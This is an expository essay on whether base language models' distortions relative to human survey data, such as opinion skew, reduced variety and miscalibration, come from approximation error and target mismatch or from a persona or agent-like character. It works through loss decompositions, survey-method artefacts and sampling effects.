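# Approximation error or character: explaining the distributional distortions of base language models

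## The three symptoms and the two explanations

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot with further training. Because a base model learns only how text continues, a large sample of its output should resemble a large sample of human writing, but the resemblance is imperfect. When researchers ask base models survey questions, the answers are skewed relative to those of the surveyed population, and simulated members of different groups disagree less than real members do. The probability a model assigns to an answer can also differ from how often such answers are right.

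These distortions have two common explanations. One is that they are the errors of an imperfect predictor, much as a weather model might run a degree too warm. The other is that they are signs of character, either because the model has a default persona whose traits affect whatever it writes or because it is an agent whose preferences show in the text. Which explanation is correct matters to social scientists who use base models in place of survey respondents. It also bears on whether a language model has aims of its own, apart from those of the characters it writes.

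### How a base model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop.

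Training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $p$ for the distribution of the training text and $q$ for the model's. The average loss is then

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. So the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the training text.

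For example, suppose that after some opening the training text continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30%. A model that gives the words these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). The loss is higher both for an underconfident model that gives each word 50% (0.69) and for an overconfident one that gives "tea" 90% (0.76).

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the conditions under which this result leads to a faithful imitation of people. With enough data and complete training, the model approaches its corpus, and if the corpus is representative, the corpus approaches what people write. Each step can fail separately. Limited data, capacity or optimisation leaves a gap between model and corpus, called approximation error. An unrepresentative corpus leaves a gap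 between corpus and people, called target mismatch, so even a model that has learned its corpus perfectly will still look distorted when compared with a survey.

### Why the test needs base models

Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, then reinforce helpful and accurate responses and weaken the rest. The objective is no longer to match a body of text. Kang and colleagues add that post-training aims for predictability, meaning that the model gives much the same answer to the same prompt in one consistent voice. If a post-trained model departs from human data, that may therefore be a result its developers trained for. The pure-predictor account, on which a model only estimates how text continues, does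 not imply that such a model will match human data.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci agreed about equally well with very conservative and very liberal respondents (0.772 and 0.768). For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had post-trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. Anyone who measured only the later model would find a liberal tilt and might attribute it to language models in general. Post-training also tends to reduce variety and worsen calibration, so measuring only post-trained models could lead to the same mistake about the other symptoms.

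This restriction means that most of the evidence comes from smaller models with public weights, because developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models.

### The three symptoms

Opinion skew is a gap between the distribution of a model's answers and the distribution of answers in a population. Say that 50% of survey respondents answer "agree", 30% "unsure" and 20% "disagree", while a model gives 65%, 25% and 10%. The usual summary is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

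$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

Here the measure is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15, so 15 of every 100 answers would have to change for the two distributions to agree. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight base models answered 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey in free text, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The average total variation distance from the human answers was between 0.25 and 0.27, while a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same share, scored 0.27. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as no closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does. On the Wasserstein distance, which grows with how far answers must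 move along the scale, the base models beat the uniform distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The models miss the exact shares, but their answers tend to be close to the right ones. Some of the remaining distance probably comes from the sorting step, since the sorting model and a human annotator agreed on only 74% of a test sample.

Loss of variety can occur within a group or between groups. As an example of loss within a group, suppose 100 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with 20 at each point. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 2. If 80 of 100 simulated people answer 3, ten answer 2 and ten answer 4, the mean is still 3 but the variance is only 0.2. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered comparison on 22 questions, reports a similar pattern. The simulated averages were mostly good, with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but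 the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do, which a check of averages alone would have missed.

To illustrate lost variety between groups, suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, but the figures in a model's simulated groups are 74% and 46%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 28, or 70% of its true size, which is roughly the compression Grief-Albert and colleagues measured in base models. If the groups are of equal size, overall support is 60% in both cases, so there is no opinion skew. Each simulated group is also slightly more divided than the real one, because 74% and 46% are both closer to an even split, so no variety is lost within the groups. One kind of lost variety can therefore occur without the other, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

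Calibration failure is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. To measure confidence on open questions, they sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the share of answers in the largest group.

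Expected calibration error turns such gaps into one number. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) define it in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, one sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

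Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 30 right, and gives another 50 at 90% confidence and gets 45 right. The first group's accuracy is 60%, which is 0.10 below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence. Each group holds half the answers, so the error is half of 0.10 plus half of zero, or 0.05. This number depends on how one draws the bins. It also doesn't measure how informative the confidence is, since a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of zero.

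Prediction training should be better at removing calibration failure than either of the other two symptoms. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that if a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its loss simply by taking some probability off its favoured answer in those cases. If training failed to make such an easy improvement, we would need to explain why.

### Three accounts of the cause

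*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), gives the fullest early statement of the pure-predictor account. It distinguishes the simulator, the trained model, from the simulacra, the characters and processes that appear in its text. A character may want things, but the model relates to it roughly as the laws of physics relate to a person, and would just as readily continue the text of someone with opposite wants. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) adds a mechanism. To predict the next word well, a model must infer from the context what its likely author believes and intends, and it can do so without the model as a whole holding any beliefs. On the pure-predictor account, every distortion comes from approximation error or target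 mismatch.

The persona account is easiest to state using Kang and colleagues' description of a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, each with a weight that depends on the context. In a pure predictor, those weights follow the training text. A default persona is a set of traits that gets extra weight even where neither the prompt nor the training text supports it. Marks and colleagues call this idea the persona selection model. They develop it mainly for post-trained assistants and mention only briefly that a base model might also have a persona behind its characters.

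The agent account holds that a model's outputs depend on its own preferences about outcomes. Marks and colleagues describe agency, roughly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. This claim is stronger than the persona account, because a cheerful persona would make text cheerful wherever it appeared, while an agent's text should change with what the agent stands to gain. Few people defend this view of base models. Marks and colleagues call it especially extreme and set it aside, and Shanahan and colleagues reject it outright.

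### Why "noise or character" is too coarse

An error can be systematic without being a trait, so a distortion that keeps recurring in the same direction could still be approximation error rather than character.

In a toy experiment, Andreas generated a small encyclopedia in which a third of the articles came from authors who believe one set of propositions, A, a third from authors who believe a different set, B, and a third from authors who believe both sets. A small network trained to predict these articles then produced 31% A-type articles, 33% B-type, and 36% that only authors who believe both sets could have written. The surplus in the last group may be chance, but there is also a reason to expect it. Whenever the network loses track of the author type and includes a single B proposition in an A article, the article counts as the work of someone who believes both sets. Imperfect memory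 would therefore always shift the output towards credulity, but this would not be a reason to call the network itself credulous.

Factual errors are a weightier case. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a well-calibrated base model generates plausible falsehoods about arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect false birthdays at least 20% of the time, even when the training data contain no mistakes. Retraining the model from another random starting point might well change which wrong dates it gives, but not the lower limit on how often it gives them. The frequency of errors would therefore be systematic, even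 though the individual errors would be random and the explanation involves no disposition to lie.

Some systematic distortions come from the questionnaire. Grief-Albert and colleagues collected free-text answers because models that choose among lettered options tend to favour particular positions in the list. If the first option is the liberal one, a bias toward A will look like a political opinion.

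Other distortions disappear when the comparison changes. The model in the earlier example answered 65%, 25% and 10% where the public answered 50%, 30% and 20%. If the people who wrote its training text would also have answered 65%, 25% and 10%, the model has made no error, and the 0.15 measures the distance between those writers and the public. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) makes the general point that whatever is over-represented in training data becomes over-represented in output. Pew asked its 59 questions in September 2019, but the models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested had learned from text that ran into 2024 and 2025, so some of the apparent lean may reflect how opinion changed over those five years.

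Error and character are also compatible explanations. A model too small to represent every kind of speaker might default to a few common ones, and this shortfall would look like a persona. This makes it easy for each account to absorb awkward results. Marks and colleagues, for instance, blame the underlying model's limited capability for mistakes that no human character would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that defenders of the persona account can invoke approximation error when a persona fits badly. A defender of the pure-predictor account can trace any apparent trait to some group of writers in a corpus that nobody has fully examined, and a defender of the agent account can suppose that the agent predicts faithfully whenever that suits it. With enough such freedom, all three accounts fit any lean, any loss of variety and any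 calibration curve, so we need to ask which results each one rules out.

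## Which distribution a base model should match

A claim that a base model's answers are skewed requires a reference distribution. Researchers use at least four different ones, often without saying which, and a model that matches one perfectly will usually not match the others.

### Four candidate targets

A base model could be expected to match its training corpus as a whole. If 60% of the documents that take a side on rent control support it, a large and varied sample of the model's writing should support it about 60% of the time. But training sets a narrower target, which is the distribution of text that would follow a particular prompt. After the opening of a newspaper column, the model should continue as newspaper columns do, whatever the rest of the corpus is like. Social scientists usually want the model to match the answers of a surveyed population. For questions of fact, another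 possible target is the correct answer, which the corpus may get wrong.

Suppose the corpus splits 60/40 in favour of rent control and a poll of the population splits 50/50. A model that reproduces the corpus exactly has a total variation distance of zero from the corpus and of (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10 from the population. Someone who had only the poll would report a ten-point lean. More training on this corpus would not remove this lean, because the 60/40 model has an average loss of 0.673 and a model that answered 50/50 would have a higher loss of 0.693.

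The distribution a perfect predictor should match also depends on the prompt. Suppose 90% of the relevant documents are columns and comments, of which 62% support rent control, and 10% are interview transcripts, of which 42% do. Overall support is still 60%. If the experimenter writes the prompt as an interview, a perfect predictor should support rent control only 42% of the time. Compared with the poll, it then leans against the policy, although its corpus leans in favour. If the experimenter rewrote the prompt as a column, the predictor would lean in favour too.

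Factual accuracy can conflict with prediction in the same way. If 30% of the texts that mention a popular misconception repeat it as fact, a perfect predictor will repeat it 30% of the time, and an examiner will mark each repetition wrong.

### Whom base models resemble

The best-known early evidence uses the surveyed population as its target. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the American public and with 60 demographic groups. The base models resembled one another, agreeing most with people who had lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Roman Catholic affiliation. OpenAI's davinci had an agreement score of 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with people earning $100,000 or more, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored slightly higher with the richer group. They suggested that the base models were alike because they had all learned from snapshots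 of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers, which would be a case of target mismatch.

These differences are small and don't describe one consistent respondent. On average across traits such as income and religion, the group that davinci matched best overall was its best match on only 56% of topics.

Later work that averaged over many prompts found little political leaning in base models. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to eleven models, in three wordings and with ten introductory requests, and placed each model on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The base models all scored near zero, with wide margins of uncertainty, and their instruction-tuned versions scored further left. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) found the same contrast in news articles written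 by language models, where only the instruction-tuned models showed a significant political shift.

A score near zero does not show that a base model matches any of the four targets, because zero is just the midpoint of the political scale. A model that agrees with every statement and its opposite scores zero, and so does one that answers at random. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, leaned moderately left when the prompt was "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". A predictor's answers should depend on the prompt, as in the rent-control example, but these two requests barely suggest different kinds of writer, so much of the difference is probably instability.

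### The political content of training corpora

If base models lean politically, their training text may lean the same way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about a million English documents from the corpora behind three families of open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. Left-leaning documents made up 3.1% to 4.5% of each corpus and right-leaning ones 1.4% to 2.2%, so between 62% and 72% of the documents that leaned either way leaned left. The true imbalance may be larger, since the labelling method found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

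The team then compared corpora and models on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents in support ($S$) and in opposition ($O$) and calculated

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, over many wordings. The base version of OLMo 3 had stances that correlated at 0.92 and 0.91 with those in its two pretraining corpora. Falcon's correlation was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because that model gave so many unusable answers.

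This can be consistent with the near-zero scores that Faulborn and colleagues found, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the stances. Suppose a corpus has stances of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 on three issues and a model has 0.06, 0.02 and −0.04. The correlation is 1, although the model's stances are all close to neutral. Ceron and colleagues did find the signal in base models rather weak. They showed that base models have roughly the right pattern of opinions across issues, but not whether those opinions are the right strength.

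A correlation of 1 between a model's stances and its corpus's would not settle which explanation is right. A model whose stances were exactly twice as strong as its corpus's would also correlate at 1, and a default persona could exaggerate stances in this way. Ruling this out would require comparing the stances themselves, issue by issue. Even that comparison would use the whole corpus as the target, although the models were responding to a particular kind of prompt.

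### What the correlation shows about cause

Ceron and colleagues, with good reason, call their correlations associative rather than causal. Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the 95% interval for OLMo's 0.92 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The stances of the pretraining corpora also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never seen as with its own. The result fits the idea that base models absorb the general slant of English-language web text, but it can't show that a particular model follows its own corpus.

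In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models match their training corpus or the surveyed population. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases that pollsters had asked the public about and searched five open corpora by keyword for documents on each case. They then had a language model score how far each document supported the court's decision, and asked eight models the poll questions. The models' answers followed the training text and showed no strong correlation with the public's, as target mismatch predicts. However, this is only indirect evidence about base models, because all eight models had been through post-training and only two had been trained on exactly the corpus under study.

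To show that training text causes a model's lean, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answers change. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual corpora and continued a model's pretraining on it. It reports that this made models more favourable towards the Chinese government, so political text in pretraining can move a model's opinions. But as Xu and colleagues point out, experiments of this kind nearly always add text to a finished model, because repeating the initial training is expensive. Documents concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same documents scattered through trillions of tokens, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary base model's lean comes from its corpus.

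Corpora now also contain text written by chatbots, so a base model that leans the way an assistant does may be predicting its corpus accurately. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found that the base models they tested showed as little bias as the instruction-tuned versions on a test of stereotypes about combinations of race and gender. One possible explanation they offer is that developers had already put some safety work into the base models. If so, "base" would be a matter of degree, and a lean that seemed to come from prediction alone might partly result from that safety work.

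### Letters and positions

A model's answer often reflects the layout of the options, although all these comparisons assume that it reflects their content. In the usual method, the experimenter prints the question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. The experimenter then rescales these probabilities to add up to one, so any preference for a letter is counted as an opinion.

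In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured the spread of each model's answers by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the answers divided by that of an even split, so that 1 means every option is equally likely. The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. People divide almost evenly when asked their sex, and nearly all say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model's answers, however, had much the same entropy whatever the question. Among base models, entropy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and someone who looked only at this trend might conclude that larger models represent a wider range of people.

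The trend disappeared when the researchers asked each question with the options in different orders and averaged the answers. Base models of every size then had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. The earlier differences had come mostly from a preference for "A" that was strongest in small models.

Suppose a question has two options, "male" and "female". A small model gives option "A" a probability of 80% whichever sex it stands for, and a larger model gives it 60%. When "male" comes first, the small model seems to describe a population that is 80% male, with a normalised entropy of 0.72, and the larger model one that is 60% male, with an entropy of 0.97. When "female" comes first, the majorities reverse. Averaged over both orders, each model answers 50/50, with an entropy of 1, because its answers contained no information about sex.

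This casts doubt on the earlier finding about which groups base models resemble. If a model answers 50/50 regardless of the question, its total variation distance is 0.05 from a group that splits 55/45 and 0.30 from a group that splits 80/20. It will appear to represent the more divided group far better, even though its answers don't reflect either group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this on the opinion surveys used by Santurkar and colleagues. Among income, ideology and religious groups, those with answers closest to an even split were low earners, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups the models had seemed to resemble. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had matched badly, were the furthest from an even split in their categories. The original scores may well be right, since Santurkar's team had confirmed that their results held when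 they reordered the options. But a high score doesn't show that the training data came from a pool of low-income, moderate writers.

Even with the order randomised, these base models split evenly on whether they had given birth in the past year. Hardly any group of writers would divide that way, so target mismatch is an implausible explanation. More likely, the models could not use the lettered format well enough for the content to affect their answers, which is one argument for collecting free-text answers, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did.

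A preference for a letter is also a different thing from sensitivity to order, although many bias scores combine them. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate the two by asking each question once for every rotation of its options. If the model always chooses the same content, its answers land once on each letter and cannot favour any of them. Only questions on which the choice changes, or "flips", can make the totals uneven. Let $f$ be the share of all answers that falls on each letter, $g$ the same shares among the questions that flip, and FL the fraction of questions that flip. Then

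$$\mathrm{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{std}(g),$$

where std is the standard deviation across letters. Two quite different models can have the same score. With four options, a model that flips on 20% of questions and answers "A" every time on those will choose "A" for 40% of all its answers. So will a model that flips on 80% of questions and chooses "A" for about 44% of its answers to them.

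Across 41 pretrained and post-trained models and 12 benchmarks, the fraction of flips fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probability. This is a particular problem for opinion research, because a faithful predictor should give the options nearly equal probabilities when people are evenly divided, and a slight preference for a letter can then decide which side appears to win. Ok and colleagues also found that a common remedy, dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter, mainly reduces the lean toward particular letters and leaves most of the flips.

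### Preferences for certain wordings

Reordering can't remove a preference for a particular word. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested matched base and instruction-tuned models on factual questions for which "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, and found a moderate lean towards "No" in all of them. The lean was usually smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. But on one set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time and got 59% right. When they subtracted its average preference for each word, measured on a separate sample of questions, accuracy rose to about 88%, so the model had information that its preference for one word had kept out of its answers.

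In an opinion survey, a lean towards "No" looks like disagreement, so it will make the model seem conservative if most of the statements are left-wing. A correction worked out for one case seldom transfers well to another. Bhatt and Ivanova count a transfer as successful if it keeps at least 80% of the improvement. Only 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats met that standard, as did 22% of transfers between sets of questions. Researchers therefore have to measure the lean again for each prompt. The poor transfer also means that the lean behaves more like a product of the model and the prompt together than like a fixed trait of the model.

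Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, applies a similar correction to questions about values. The experiments date from 2022 and used PaLM, then one of Google's largest language models, with items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. PaLM favoured phrases such as "very important" and in some cases gave almost nothing to phrases containing "rather", whatever the question was about. Johnson estimated the probability of each phrase in neutral contexts, divided the model's answers by it and rescaled:

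$$p_{\text{adj}}(a \mid q) \propto \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a)}.$$

If a model gives "very important" 80% and "not important" 20%, but would give them 60% and 40% without a real question, the adjusted probabilities are about 73% and 27%. On a question about the importance of religion, the adjustment roughly halved PaLM's probability for "very important".

The correction also changes what is being estimated. People may write "very important" more often than "rather important", and if so, a good predictor should favour it. Dividing out that preference gives a useful estimate of how much the question shifts the model's answers, but it no longer estimates what text would come next. Johnson likewise distinguishes between measuring a model's behaviour as it stands and measuring the associations beneath its habits of phrasing. One passage of the thesis goes further and describes replacing the model's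 preference with the frequencies found in the human survey. This would pull the model's answers towards the data they are to be compared with, so any agreement would be partly a result of the correction.

The set of options also affects the distribution. In Johnson's example, removing "not at all important" lowers "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises "not very important" from 7% to 15%, so the ratio between them falls from twelve to five. The ratio would have stayed at twelve if the model had shared out the missing probability in proportion among the remaining options.

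### Variety lost to sampling settings

When researchers generate answers instead of reading off probabilities, they choose how to draw each token, and common choices make the output less varied than the model's own distribution. One setting is the temperature, $T$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, and at 0.2 it becomes 88/12. As the temperature approaches zero, every simulated person gives the majority answer. Santurkar and colleagues applied the same kind of operation to human data to reduce a group's spread of opinion to its most common view.

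Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens. A program might keep only the most probable options that together reach 80%. If five answers have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first three and rescales them to 47%, 35% and 18%, so the two answers that should appear 15% of the time never do. In longer text the program repeats the cut at every token, which removes unusual phrasings as well as unusual opinions. The experimenter's choice of sampling method explains this loss of variety without any need for approximation error or a persona.

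### Checks before a skew counts as a distortion

Suppose a base model agrees with a statement 65% of the time and 50% of the public does. The experimenter should first check that the answers were sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, and how many of them were unusable. Weeber and colleagues found that base models often ignored the requested format or listed several options at once. If the experimenter discards such replies, the rest may not be typical.

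Suppose the sampling was sound and nearly all the replies were usable. Averaging over both orders of the options then lowers agreement from 65% to 60%. Next, the experimenter gives the model the opposite statement, and it agrees 46% of the time, which implies 54% support for the original. Averaging 60% and 54% gives 57% and removes the effect of any general tendency to agree. Eight of the 15 points were therefore effects of the question format.

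The remaining comparison is with the training text. If passages in the corpus that follow similar questions support the statement 55% of the time, give or take four points, the model's 57% is within the margin of error of its proper target. Target mismatch then explains five more points of the gap, and the last two could be chance. If those passages supported the statement only 45% of the time, the model would be 12 points away from its training text, which would count as a distortion.

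This last step is the hardest. Few prompts occur in a corpus often enough for researchers to count their continuations, so researchers have to judge which passages are similar enough to include. Many commercial developers also disclose almost nothing about their training data. When a model's corpus is closed, a bias that persists through every change of format could still be either target mismatch or a real distortion.

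## What approximation error predicts

Once a researcher has ruled out the question format, the sampling settings and target mismatch, any remaining gap is a difference between the base model and its training text. Approximation error explains some of these gaps much better than others. Training penalises every departure from the text, some heavily and others hardly at all, so an imperfect predictor should be wrong in recognisable ways.

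### Three sources of error

A base model's loss is the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model from it, and approximation error is the whole of that divergence. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, divide it further. Let $q_N$ be the best predictor that a network with $N$ parameters can represent, and $q$ the predictor that training actually produces. Then

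$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_N)}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_N)}_{\text{data and optimisation}}.$$

The capacity term is the error that comes from having too few parameters to represent every regularity in the text. In a similar decomposition, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes that this error remains even with unlimited data. The rest of the error arises because training uses a finite sample and stops after a finite number of steps. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) treats those two causes separately and uses "approximation error" only for the capacity term, whereas here the name covers all three.

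Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ estimates the entropy of the text. They put $E$ at 1.69 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a published graph, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and put $E$ at 1.82. The correction matters for how much error a model has left. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula implies about 0.09 nats of capacity error and 0.14 from data and optimisation. The corrected one implies about 0.08 of each. The estimated total fell from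 0.23 to 0.16 although the model was the same.

Even the corrected figures are rough. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. Extended to much larger models, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. *Skaling* (2026) also reports a better fit from a formula in which model size and data interact, so simply adding a term for each may misstate their shares of the error. The error cannot be calculated by subtracting the entropy from a model's loss, because the entropy is not known.

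### Random and systematic parts

Capacity error is mostly systematic, because retraining with another seed does not increase the network's capacity. Error from limited data depends on which documents are in the corpus. It would change with a new corpus from the same sources but not with retraining on the same one, so a quirk of the sample can recur in every run and be mistaken for something more fundamental. Optimisation error varies with the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Part of it is probably constant across seeds, because common patterns get far more updates than rare ones.

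One can separate the two parts exactly. Let $q_s$ be the model from seed $s$, and let $\bar q$ be the distribution that results from averaging the models' log-probabilities and rescaling. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_s) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,q_s).$$

The first term on the right is the systematic error that all the models share, and the second is the random error that averaging removes.

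Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged models in this way. The models were trained on the same 200 million tokens and differed only in their random seed. According to the fitted curves, a single model with 300 million parameters has a loss of about 3.60 nats, and the average of infinitely many such models would have a loss of 3.34, so about a quarter of a nat of the single model's loss was random. A single model of unlimited size would have reached only 3.43. These models made up to 16 passes over a very small corpus, so the random share of the loss is probably much lower in a base model trained on trillions of tokens.

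### A model that cannot tell two speakers apart

Suppose a corpus contains two equally common kinds of speaker. Faced with a certain statement, one kind agrees 90% of the time and the other 50%. A model that can't tell them apart has to give "agree" the same probability, $x$, for both. Since 70% of all the answers are "agree", its average loss is

$$L(x) = -0.7\ln x - 0.3\ln(1-x).$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means $0.7/x = 0.3/(1-x)$, or $x = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.611. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of speaker would have a loss of 0.325 on one kind and 0.693 on the other, or 0.509 on average. Pooling them therefore raises the loss by about 0.10 nats per answer.

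The model loses the 40-point difference between the groups but gets the overall rate of agreement exactly right. It is also calibrated, because when it gives "agree" a probability of 70%, 70% of the answers are "agree". Checking only the average and the calibration would therefore not reveal the missing difference.

The variety of answers to this one statement has not changed either, since 30% of the simulated speakers still disagree. The loss of variety appears when the same speakers answer several statements. Out of ten such statements, real speakers agree with about nine or about five, depending on which kind of speaker they are. Most of the pooling model's simulated speakers agree with about seven.

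Usually a model will have some idea who is speaking. Suppose it identifies the speaker's group correctly 80% of the time. Its best prediction is then 82% when the text suggests the more agreeable group and 58% when it suggests the other. Averaged over the real members of each group, the predictions are 77% and 63%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 14, but the overall average is still 70% and the predictions are still calibrated. To compress the gap to 70% of its true size, roughly what Grief-Albert and colleagues measured, the model would have to identify the group correctly about 92% of the time. An error rate of only about 8% could therefore account for their result, though this arithmetic doesn't show that it does.

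When one group is rare, the model's predictions are much less accurate for that group than for the majority. If only 5% of speakers belong to the group that agrees half the time, a model that can't tell the groups apart will predict 88% agreement, which is two points too low for the majority and 38 points too high for the minority. This error raises the average loss by only about 0.02 nats per answer, so a network with limited capacity gains less from learning this distinction than from learning one between large groups. As a result, the model's answers for small groups should be the first to resemble everyone else's.

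Pooling is an error only if the context indicates which kind of speaker is answering. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) points out that the lowest achievable loss depends on how much text the model can see. If the prompt doesn't indicate the kind of speaker, 70% is the correct prediction and the extra 0.10 nats is part of the text's entropy.

### When the average survives

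The overall average came out right because the model could move its prediction up or down freely. To see why this matters, take any set of $n$ answers and let the model add a constant $b$ to its log-odds of "agree" on all of them. If $x_i$ is the resulting probability for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the text says "agree" and 0 when it does not, then

$$\frac{dL}{db} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i).$$

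When training has found the best value of $b$, this slope is zero, and the average prediction equals the actual rate of agreement. This is the simplest case of local loss optimality, the condition that no adjustment from a stated family would lower the loss. The result holds even if the model is crude in other respects, but the model must be able to make the adjustment on this set of answers separately from others, and the set must have appeared in training often enough for the adjustment to be worth making.

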